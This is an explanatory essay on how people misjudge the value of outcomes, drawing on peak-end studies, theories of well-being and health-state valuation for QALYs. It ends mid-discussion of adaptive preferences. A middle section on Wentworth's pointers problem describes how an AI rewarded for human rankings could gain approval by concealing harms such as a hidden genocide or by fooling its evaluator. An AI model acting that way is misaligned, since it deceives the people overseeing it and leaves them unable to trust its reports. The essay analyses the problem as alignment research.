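# When people misjudge how good an outcome is: perceived value, actual value and the use of human estimates as a target

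## What it means to misjudge how good something is

People often have to judge how good an outcome is without observing it directly, so they rely on a substitute. Suppose a company offers a woman a job. She has read the advertisement, talked with her future manager for an hour and walked through the office once, and she concludes that the job will be very good for her. A year later, she dreads going to work. The office is noisy, "flexible hours" turned out to mean evening calls, and she stopped enjoying the higher salary after a few weeks.

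The perceived value of an outcome, or the estimate, is how good an evaluator judges it to be, given what the evaluator sees and believes. The actual value is how good the outcome is for the person, or by what the person cares about (which may include other people's lives), whether or not anyone judges it correctly. A representation is what the evaluator sees in place of the outcome. In this example, it consists of the advertisement, the interview and the walk through the office. No instrument measures actual value directly, so a study of such errors needs a benchmark, which is a measure used in its place. A researcher could ask the woman how she feels at random moments of the working day, or ask her after a year how satisfied she is. The two answers may disagree, and deciding which to trust is partly a philosophical question.

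Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied the gap between perceived and actual value. The gap matters in practice because estimates of value are often used as targets, which people, institutions or AI systems are selected, paid or trained to increase.

### The estimate and its errors

A standard way to write the estimate is as an expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each of them is:

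estimate = E[V | s, b]

Here V is the actual value, s is what the evaluator sees, and b is what she believes, including about herself. If the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is worth 8 to her on a ten-point scale and a 30% chance that it is worth 3, her estimate is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. Few people do this sum in their heads, but writing it out helps to show where their estimates go wrong.

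Some of these errors come from missing information. The woman visited the office on a quiet afternoon, so s did not include the noise. She also misread the phrase about flexible hours. Even with a complete and correct picture of the job, her estimate could have been wrong, because she also had to predict her own reactions to it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, cite two experiments in which people were poor at predicting whether they would like the same yogurt, ice cream or music more or less after having it repeatedly for a week. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, name two causes of false predictions: people underestimate how far they will get used to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be attending to. The woman could make both mistakes about her new salary. She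 may also expect to like the job because it resembles an earlier one that she remembers as better than it was.

The error is the estimate minus the actual value. An estimate of 6.5 is bound to be wrong for a job that is worth either 8 or 3, even if the woman reasoned well. If 70% of the jobs that look like this one are worth 8, people who reason as she does will underrate the good jobs by 1.5 points and overrate the bad ones by 3.5. This is random error, because the errors cancel over many jobs. If only half of such jobs are worth 8, their average value is 5.5, so the same reasoning overrates them by 1 point on average, which is bias. Missing information produces only random error as long as evaluators have the right idea of what is likely to be hidden from them. It produces bias when they don't, for instance when an employer shows the office only on quiet afternoons and applicants fail to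 allow for it.

Averaging many people's judgments reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If n evaluators share a bias of size B, and their random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of their average is B² + σ²/n. With B = 1 and σ = 2, the expected squared error is 5 for one evaluator and 1.04 for a hundred, and adding more evaluators can't bring it below 1.

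### What "actual value" could mean

Philosophers use the word "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. The woman's salary is good for her as a means. Theories of what is ultimately good for a person fall into three main families. Derek Parfit set out this division in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* still describes it as the standard one, though it argues for a more expansive division.

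On hedonistic theories, the best outcome for someone is the one that would make their life happiest, usually meaning the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The woman made a mistake if her year at the company felt worse than she expected. Her later account of the year is only evidence of how it felt, because she can be wrong about past feelings as well as future ones.

According to desire-fulfilment theories, a person's good consists in getting what they want over their life as a whole. Suppose someone took a job because she wanted to develop a treatment that helps patients, but the company shelves everything she makes. By this standard, she has misjudged the job even if she never finds out and is content with it. A gruelling job that did produce the treatment might not be a mistake. Desires based on false beliefs are a problem for these theories, so some philosophers count only informed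 preferences, which are those a person would have with full and vivid knowledge of the options.

According to objective list theories, some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and other things are bad for them in the same way. On this view, the woman may enjoy the job, know every fact about it and want it wholeheartedly, and still be wrong about its value because it leaves her no time for friends. Critics reply that something can hardly be good for a person if she has no interest in it and gets no enjoyment from it, and they question who should decide what belongs on the list.

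Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that a good life takes more than good experiences. Nozick imagined a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses the programme in advance, and once inside she does not know she is in a tank. Nozick thought she should not plug in for life. He argued that people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

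If hedonism is true, refusing a good enough programme is a mistake. Hedonists can answer that people refuse for other reasons, such as doubt that the machine would work, duties to others, or attachment to the life they know. Someone who learned that her present life had been a programme all along might be just as reluctant to leave it. That reply has some force, and the thought experiment does not settle which theory is right. But it does show a limit of using people's own reports as a benchmark. The person in the tank would report high pleasure at every moment and high satisfaction whenever anyone asked, so a study that relied on her reports would record a complete success, even if she wanted to write a novel and had not written one.

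### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists long avoided these questions by inferring what is good for people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) trace this habit to a change in the meaning of "utility". For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain. Kahneman and his coauthors call this experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Modern economists mean decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. They dropped the older meaning because they believed that feelings can't be measured and that choices already provide all the necessary information, since rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most of it.

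The three authors reply to the argument about measurement that people's reports of pleasure and pain vary systematically with the physical stimulus, and that the pattern is much the same from person to person. They answer the argument from choice with an example. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

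Most people have working memories, but they too can learn only from what they remember. The authors therefore divide experienced utility further. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's later verdict on a whole episode, and predicted utility is a belief about how an episode will feel. Total utility is a standard for judging all of these, built up from the moments. The authors lay down three conditions for it. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves the total unchanged, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode by a better part improves the whole. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

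∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero for a neutral moment. Length therefore counts in full, while the order of the moments does not count at all. One might object that order plainly matters, since a strenuous walk is less welcome after a morning of tennis. The authors answer that such effects already show up in how the walk feels, and so in u(t).

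It also follows that adding pain to the end of a painful episode can never make it better. People's judgments often break this rule. In one study, subjects read series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad each episode had been. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, though it contains everything in the shorter series plus five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the worst and last ratings predicts this, since it is 8 for the short series and 6 for the long one. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, and they use the term "duration neglect" for the small effect that an episode's length has on these judgments.

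### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked whether the same pattern would lead people to choose extra pain for themselves. Their subjects were 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose, without his knowledge, to about 15°C. Half the students began with the long trial. Throughout both trials, each student turned a knob to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14.

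The first minute felt about the same in both trials, with mean readings at 60 seconds of 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the last half-minute of the long trial, the reading fell by an average of 2.65 points, but the water was still unpleasant. The experimenter then told the students that they would repeat one of the two trials and let each of them choose which. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, though anyone minimising their pain would have chosen the short one.

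Students who felt more relief were more likely to prefer the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 preferred it, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In the larger group, the mean discomfort reading was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If 8.5 stands for the worst moment, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, although the long trial contains more discomfort in total.

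Kahneman and colleagues found no good reason for the students' choice. Most students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choice, compared with 0.80 for remembered discomfort. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice did not "seem to make much sense". The researchers also doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. In a repetition without the knob, 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial, so reporting discomfort had not produced the result. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin warn that the exact pattern may be specific to short, uniformly unpleasant episodes in which people have nothing to do but endure.

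### Colonoscopy

A hospital trial tested the idea on patients who could benefit from remembering a procedure as less unpleasant. Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, can catch cancer early, but only in people willing to undergo it. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 outpatients to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which version they had received. They reported their pain every minute during the procedure and rated the whole procedure after the sedation had worn off.

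Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group, while the worst pain was almost the same in both. The extended group remembered less total discomfort, rating it 4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Fewer of them ranked the examination as the worst in a list of eight unpleasant experiences (8.3% compared with 14.0%).

The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves patients' memory of a colonoscopy, but its evidence that this brings them back is weak. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the usual group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could easily produce. The extension appeared to raise the odds of returning, by 41% (confidence interval 2% to 96%), only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal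 findings.

The patient study also gives a fairer picture of memory than the cold-water experiment does alone. Patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) alone, and only weakly with duration (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results from many kinds of experience and found much the same. The peak-end average predicted later evaluations well (a correlation of 0.58), about as well as the plain average of all the moments did, and duration had essentially no effect. So people remember fairly well how intense an experience was, but their evaluations leave out how long it lasted.

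Adding more raters would not correct the omission. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe an earlier colonoscopy study in which physicians rated their patients' overall discomfort and neglected duration just as the patients did. Redelmeier and colleagues describe the failures of memory as systematic and predictable, which makes them a bias in the sense given above.

### Memory or the moments as the benchmark

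Calling the students' choice a mistake treats the experience of each moment as the benchmark and memory as a faulty estimate of it. The best argument for doing so relies on people's own standards. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people universally agree that the length of a pain matters when someone draws their attention to it. Subjects who saw hypothetical profiles of a long and a short trial side by side almost never chose the long one. The students in the experiment compared two memories instead, so they never made the comparison that would have shown them the problem.

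Kahneman and colleagues also gave an argument for trusting memory, contrary to their own conclusion. A patient who only hears the two procedures described will probably refuse the extra pain, but a patient who has been through both will generally prefer to repeat the longer one. People usually consider first-hand experience a better basis for a choice than a description. The researchers doubted that there is a simple answer to which preference should have authority.

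Memories also have effects of their own, which is a reason for a study to look beyond the end of an episode, but not a reason to trust people's memories as a measure of what the episode was like. People enjoy recalling a safari for years, and a patient who remembers a test as tolerable may return for another that saves her life. Someone who judges an episode by how each moment feels can count these effects too, because the pleasure of recollection and the years added by early treatment also consist of moments.

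The case against judging an outcome by how each moment felt is clearer when someone knowingly cares about something else. A climber may accept weeks of misery for an ascent that she will be glad to have made, and on a desire theory she need not be wrong. The students were not in her position, since nothing they said suggested that they had put up with the extra half-minute for the sake of a better memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin limit their standard to cases where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and cold water is a very clear case.

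Neither benchmark settles whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure to improve how patients remember it. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, argues that patients would consider extra pain without immediate clinical benefit significant, so a doctor who adds it without telling them fails to respect their autonomy. Telling them might weaken the effect, but the 2003 trial could not test this because its patients did not know about the extension. In favour of the practice, Armitage cites the health benefit when more patients return, and he reports that return rates in the trial were significantly higher. The difference was significant only in the adjusted figures, so the benefit to weigh against the lack of consent is less certain than he suggests.

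## Possible worlds ranked from pictures

The students in the cold-water experiment had lived through what they were judging, but people also have to judge outcomes they will see almost nothing of, such as a policy that affects a whole country. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), describes an extreme case in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In his thought experiment, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by asking her to rank possible worlds. She can't examine an entire world, so the AI shows her some pictures, videos or descriptions of each one. In one of the worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. She would much prefer a world without it, but unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to point out, she will probably miss it and rank the two worlds about equally.

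### How the ranking rewards concealment

Suppose the AI shows her 20 random pictures of each world, and one picture in 1,000 from the world with the genocide contains some sign of it. The chance that she sees at least one sign is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. If the killers hide their work better, so that only one picture in 100,000 contains a sign, the chance falls to about 0.02%. More pictures would help, but she would need an enormous number of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a sign, she would have to look at about 3,000 pictures in the first case and about 300,000 in the second.

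Suppose also that she scores each world out of 100. She gives 80 to a world that looks pleasant in all 20 pictures, and 10 to a world if she sees a mass grave. Over many random sets of pictures, her average scores would be:

| World | Chance that she sees a sign | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide, with signs in 1 picture in 1,000 | 2% | 78.61 |
| Genocide, with signs in 1 picture in 100,000 | 0.02% | 79.99 |
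| No genocide | 0% | 80.00 |

Ending the genocide raises the score by 1.39 points and hiding it raises the score by 1.37, so hiding it earns 99% of the reward for ending it. If the effort to stop the killing also left the streets a little shabbier, and this lowered the score by 0.1 points, the world with the hidden genocide would rank higher.

An AI that tried to infer her values from these scores could also reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose it knows everything about 1,000 worlds, each containing a genocide of the less hidden kind. She marks down about 20 of them and gives the other 980 a good score. The hypothesis that she objects to genocide seems to fail in 980 cases, while the hypothesis that she objects to pictures of genocide fits every score. In Wentworth's version, the few graves she sees probably appear in pictures of news broadcasts, and the AI concludes that she prefers genocides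 to be "under-the-radar".

A more careful evaluator would allow for harms that pleasant pictures don't show. If she knows that a tenth of the worlds on offer contain a genocide of the less hidden kind, then after 20 innocent pictures she should still put the probability at 9.8% and lower her score for that world from 80 to about 73. Her scores would then have random error but no bias. However, two worlds whose pictures look alike would still get the same score even if only one contained a genocide, so hiding the graves would still raise a world's score. Her figure of one in ten would also become too low if someone searched widely for worlds that score well, since such a search tends to find "siren worlds", which look good without being good.

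### The argument without the pictures

The thought experiment illustrates a more general argument, which has three premises:

1. People care about states of the world that they cannot observe.
2. Their judgements depend only on what they observe and what they believe.
3. Two worlds can differ in something a person cares about and still leave her with the same observations and beliefs.

She may therefore judge two worlds equally good even though one is far worse by her own values. An AI could then win her approval without giving her what she values.

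Wentworth's examples suggest that people care about more than their own experience. He wants people he will never meet to be happy, and he may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though he may never find out. Similarly, a mother might have to choose between two futures for her son. In one he lives happily abroad and never writes, and in the other he dies and a stranger forges cheerful letters from him. Most parents would choose the first, although the second would give them better evidence that their son was happy. A hedonist can accept this, since the mother can care about things other than her own good.

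Wentworth puts the argument in terms of latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that she infers from what she observes. She infers that there is a tree in front of her from the light that reaches her eyes. She infers a stranger's happiness from his face and his words, and she can be wrong, because people sometimes smile when they are unhappy. Wentworth writes a person's values as a function u(X), where X stands for all the variables in her model, most of them latent. Her judgement is her estimate of u(X), the expected value E[u(X)]. An AI can raise both u(X) and E[u(X)] by improving the things she cares about, but it can also raise E[u(X)] alone by changing what she believes about them.

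A person can have values of this kind without ever working out u(X). Suppose u(X) is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, and she is choosing between two actions that affect only her neighbour. She can ignore all the other terms because they are the same for both actions. She can therefore value the happiness of millions of people she never thinks about. Even if she reasons perfectly, such choices provide no evidence of how much she values their happiness, so economists who infer what is good for people from what they choose could not detect this value.

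### Ranking actions instead

One possible repair is for the AI to stop showing pictures of the results. It could tell the person what actions it might take and ask her to rank those, so that attractive pictures would no longer earn anything. The quantity to maximise would then be

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

which is the value she expects if the AI takes action a. The "do" means that she considers what the action would cause, rather than what she could infer from news that it had happened.

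Wentworth grants that this might work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the world, unlimited computing power and an exact understanding of where the AI's actions fit into that model. Humans have none of these. Suppose the AI proposes to move a province's grain reserves to the coast. A person can't trace every consequence, and even if she had the time, she might have false beliefs about how the local militia would respond to a shortage. Some actions would not fit into her model at all, as Wentworth thinks genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model. Her judgment is still an estimate, and she now has to predict the genocide rather than recognize it.

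The AI's proposal could include a forecast that the move will lead to a massacre. That would solve the problem here, but the pictures would have worked too if the AI had chosen to include the graves. Both methods succeed when the AI already knows which facts matter to her and has reason to disclose them.

Part of the story looks dated, because present-day language models are trained on a great deal of text about genocide and can predict that nearly everyone would object to one. She could also ask whether any of the worlds contains a genocide. But if an AI's training rewards high rankings, being able to predict her objections does not give it an incentive to tell her what she would object to. Her questions would also cover only the harms she thinks of.

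### Ghosts

The person who misses the genocide is wrong about a fact. Wentworth gives a harder case, in which someone values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, there is no fact about how they are doing for her to be right or wrong about. An AI could adopt her model of the world and try to make the ghosts happy, but it would then make bad predictions. If the AI's model is accurate, it contains no ghosts, so the AI can't use it to work out how to make them happy.

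Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. The latent variables in a person's model feel to that person like pointers to real things. The problem is to say which things in the world, if any, they correspond to, and what that correspondence consists in. He thinks some concepts clearly correspond to something real. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree provides information about other trees, so "tree" refers to a pattern that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably refer to nothing real. Wentworth notes that his account of the pictures assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since an estimate can be wrong only if there is an actual value for it to differ from.

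Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that the simple version of the ghost example invites the reply that if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, so there is nothing to worry about. Demski changes the example to address this reply. Suppose a person's whole morality is based on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors, and they are why she is honest, works hard and doesn't murder her relatives. Losing the ghosts would then matter a great deal. An AI could still cope if it could predict how her values would change when she learned the truth, so Demski adds that she wouldn't trust her own reaction. She might keep her old values and drop the explanation, keep only the pleasures that never depended on ghosts, such as dancing, or try to work out which values she would have held anyway. She would want to think carefully before anyone treated her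 first response as what she really values.

One commenter on Demski's essay replied that most people's values don't depend on a single belief in this way, and that someone who stops believing in ghosts will go on protecting her family. That seems right about ghosts, but Demski has a more ordinary example. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce each other, with no single underlying condition. Suppose they are right, and an AI has a detailed model of the separate problems but no variable for depression. The AI would make a bad mistake if it aimed to convince people that depression had been cured. It would also waste what it knows if it used most people's cruder model, because the detailed one could lead to better treatment. People who want to get rid of depression would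 still want something if they learned that the concept was partly wrong, and the AI needs some way to find out what that is.

### Translating between models

Wentworth's approach to such cases is to look for a translation between the person's concepts and the AI's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but use different latent variables. They give conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variables are a function of the other's, and show that the guarantee survives if the conditions hold only approximately. This could help with the concept of depression, if it meets the conditions. The theorem doesn't cover the person looking at pictures, because it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, and the AI knows about a genocide that she does not expect. It is also unclear how many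 of the concepts people care about would meet the conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay by a reader of this work, criticizes it for big gaps and for too much hand-waving in connecting the mathematics to the examples.

A sceptic could still doubt that a person's values are anything more than her estimates of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, answer that people learn about their values from the reward signals in their brains, much as readers learn about a fictional character from the page. On this account, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values can summarise those signals compactly. People can then be wrong about their values. Someone who thinks he values power may find that he is squeamish about stepping on others to get it, and realise that he would have felt the same at any earlier time. Wentworth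 and Lorell concede that the signals may not fit any such summary, in which case the sceptic would be right. Even if they do, the account doesn't help the woman with the pictures, because she already knows that she opposes genocide and is only missing the fact that one is happening.

### Relying on a better judge

Demski distinguishes the problem of amplified values from the problem of the ghosts. The problem of amplified values is that people can't apply their values to a whole world, and it is hard to say what applying them more exactly would mean. It would remain even if the AI and the person divided the world into exactly the same things.

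A person's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish her values from her mistakes. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that standard machine-learning methods can't separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, if she ranks the two worlds equally, she may care about genocide and have missed it, or she may have noticed it and not cared. An AI needs some prior assumption about people to choose between these explanations. Armstrong suggests building in the kind of knowledge that people use when they correctly guess what others want.

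Demski proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using whatever models those people believe track the things they care about. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments, a person could reasonably trust the psychiatrist's opinion of how depressed someone is over her own. She could come to trust an AI in the same way, but she would need to believe that its estimates correlate with the truth. If the AI instead aimed at agreement with her own estimates, it could succeed by fooling her.

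This reply helps most in the case of the pictures, because the woman would no longer have to find the graves herself. She could rely on an AI with a good record to report how many people are being killed in each world. But her trust in the AI is also a judgement based on what she has been able to observe. She can check its past reports only where the truth came out later, and a well-hidden genocide is the kind of case least likely to appear in that record.

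## Illness and disability valued from written descriptions

The woman who ranked possible worlds needed a judge who knew more than she did. Such judges are easy to find for illnesses and disabilities, since patients know what their own condition is like. But health systems usually base their numerical values for states of health on the answers of members of the public, who read a few lines about a condition most of them have never had.

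### How a description becomes a number

The description often comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on five aspects of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels of difficulty for each aspect, giving 3,125 possible combinations, or health states. A value set gives each state a weight, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments offer Britain's National Health Service value for money. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) says the weights must reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public.

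Researchers usually obtain the weights with the time trade-off method. In the *Disutility Study for Adult Patients with Moderate to Severe Crohn's Disease*, for example, interviewers asked members of the public to compare living in a described state for 10 years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewers varied the length of the shorter life until the person had no preference. Suppose a man reads about a state with moderate pain and slight problems walking, and has no preference between 10 years in that state and 7 years in full health. His weight for the state is 7/10 = 0.7.

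Some states seem worse than death to the people who read about them. For these states, a common version of the method adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the bad state, and the interviewer asks how many healthy years alone would be just as good as the whole twenty. A person who answers four gives the state a weight of (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. *Health preferences and preventive care utilisation* describes the resulting scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

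A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health or its equivalent, so five years in a state weighted 0.7 count as 3.5 QALYs. Suppose a drug lifts patients from 0.7 to 0.9 for five years and costs £20,000 more than the current treatment. It gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 QALY, at a cost of £20,000. Now suppose people living in the worse state would give it a weight of 0.85, and everyone agrees on 0.9 for the better one. By the patients' weights, the drug gains only 0.25 QALYs, and the cost per QALY rises to £80,000. But a drug that kept people alive in the worse state for five more years would gain 4.25 QALYs by the patients' weights, instead of 3.5. Giving life with an illness a higher weight therefore favours treatments that prolong it and counts against treatments that relieve the illness.

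### Dialysis, imagined and lived

Patients and healthy people have long rated the same illness differently. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39. Ratings alone can't show which group is wrong, so Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues recorded patients' moods during daily life (*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, 2005).

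Haemodialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in three sessions a week of about three hours each. The researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random about once every 90 minutes or two hours. After each beep, they recorded how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Before and after the week, both groups also estimated how much of their time they spent in each mood, and the researchers converted these estimates to the same scale.

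| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week, beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined from a description of life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined by patients, had they never been ill | 1.16 | – |

On average, the healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant, but the patients found theirs pleasant. The difference in measured mood between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Because there were so few people, the figures are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3, but that is still much smaller than the drop the healthy people predicted.

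Both groups read the same description of a dialysis patient's life. When the patients imagined being the person described, they gave 0.63, close to the 0.61 they gave for a typical week of their own at that interview. So the description seems to have been fair, and the healthy people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the formula for the estimate, s was the same for both groups, and the error came from b, the beliefs readers brought to the description.

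The patients also misjudged life without kidney disease. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had it, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the joy of getting better and attributed it to being well. The patients had lived with the condition for years and still did not realize how far they had adapted.

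Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which would bias the results if happier patients were more likely to volunteer. This seems unlikely, because patients who declined rated their average mood at 0.74 on a short questionnaire. A larger limitation is that nobody measured the patients' moods before they fell ill. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Richard Lucas, 2007) used German and British surveys that had followed the same people for years. Those who became disabled reported a substantial drop in life satisfaction and little recovery afterwards. The dialysis study also measured life satisfaction and found no significant difference, but it was too small to exclude a moderate one. Together, the studies suggest that healthy people overestimate the harm of some serious conditions, but that the harm can still be lasting.

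### How large the gap is

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) pooled 30 studies in which patients and other people valued health states. Patients gave values that were 0.20 standard deviations higher on average. On a scale where full health is 1, the gap was only 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.04 when people marked a point on a line. The gap disappeared with the standard gamble, in which people state what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues had found no difference between the groups.

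The gap was much larger when patients valued their own health. In 22 of the 25 time trade-off comparisons, both groups valued a written description, and their answers differed by 0.02. In the other three, the patients valued their own health, and their values were 0.24 higher than the other group's. If that contrast is real, replacing members of the public with patients would change little as long as the patients also valued a written description. The dialysis patients do not fit this pattern, perhaps because they could recognise their own weekly routine in the description.

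There were only three comparisons, and the contrast was no longer significant after Peeters corrected for the number of tests. She offers loss aversion as another explanation. People tend to ask more for something they have than they would pay to get it, so a patient might refuse to give up years of her life for reasons unrelated to how good she finds her health.

### Why a fair description misleads

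An EQ-5D state is a list of problems. A woman who can't walk far may also have work she likes, a close family and a flat on the ground floor, but the list includes none of this. Readers could fill in some of it from general knowledge, but psychologists have proposed two reasons why they don't do this well enough. Both could also mislead the job applicant about her new salary.

People who read a description of an illness can undervalue life with it for two reasons. One is the focusing illusion, in which they attend mainly to what the illness would change. The other is that they leave out adaptation, or getting used to the condition, and imagine becoming ill when the question is about being ill for ten years. Suppose the first year in a wheelchair is worth 0.3 and each of the next nine is worth 0.85. The average is 0.795, but someone who assumes the whole decade is like the first year will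 answer 0.3.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Peter Ubel, a physician and behavioural scientist who also worked on the dialysis study, tested both with his colleagues. In 2001 they asked healthy people to think about a wide range of activities and parts of life before rating life with a disability. If a narrow focus had been lowering the ratings, this should have raised them, but it did not. Riis and colleagues cite this result and a web study by Baron and others as evidence against the focusing illusion as the cause of the gap.

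Prompts about adaptation had more effect. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) asked people to recall an upsetting event from their past and consider how their feelings about it had changed over time, then to think about how their feelings about a disability might change. People predicted a better quality of life with paraplegia after this exercise than before it. Helen McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues (2011) told members of the public how patients had adapted to rheumatoid arthritis, and on average people then valued the arthritis states more highly.

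These experiments are good evidence that people neglect adaptation unless something reminds them of it, but weaker evidence that the revised answers are correct. Participants who are asked to think about recovering from bad events can guess which answer the researchers expect, and some may have given it for that reason. The exercise could also make people overestimate how well they would adapt. Riis and colleagues accept that people can't adapt to some circumstances, and someone who remembers getting over a divorce may wrongly expect to get over constant pain too.

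### Whether patients have changed the scale

All of this treats the patients' reports as the benchmark, but the public could be right and the patients' answers too high. After a bad year, a patient might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call the same afternoon "slightly pleasant". The two groups could then give the same number while feeling quite different.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out in their own data that patients stretched vague words to fit their circumstances, but they cite two other results against this explanation. It predicts that the gap should shrink on a scale whose points have definite meanings, and Baron and others found that the gap grew. A further study by some of the same researchers found that the gap persisted on scales that do not allow such stretching. The time trade-off also provides some evidence, since its answers are in years,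 which mean the same to patients as to anyone else. However, patients must compare their own state with full health, and someone who has forgotten what full health is like might undervalue it. The dialysis patients made the opposite error and overestimated how good they would feel without the disease.

Patients might also say they are happier than they are, to spare their families or avoid seeming to complain. The dialysis patients' summaries were close to their momentary reports, so there was no sign that they exaggerated when looking back. But the two would also match if patients exaggerated in both. Riis and colleagues think this unlikely because the momentary reports were quick, frequent and spread over ordinary days.

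People also care about more than mood. Riis and colleagues list meaning, achievement and identity, which an illness could damage while leaving someone's mood intact. A violinist who loses the use of her hand may be cheerful again after two years and still be unable to do what she most wanted. On a desire theory of well-being, healthy people who dread such a loss are not simply making a bad forecast.

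### Barnes on disabled people's testimony

The violinist might say that she no longer minds. Whether to believe her depends partly on what one thinks of adaptive preferences, which people form because better options are out of reach. The social theorist Jon Elster based his account on the fable of the fox that decides the grapes are sour because it can't reach them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the idea to explain why the contentment of severely deprived people doesn't prove that their lives are going well. The same reasoning seems to justify discounting disabled people's claims that their disability is not bad for them.

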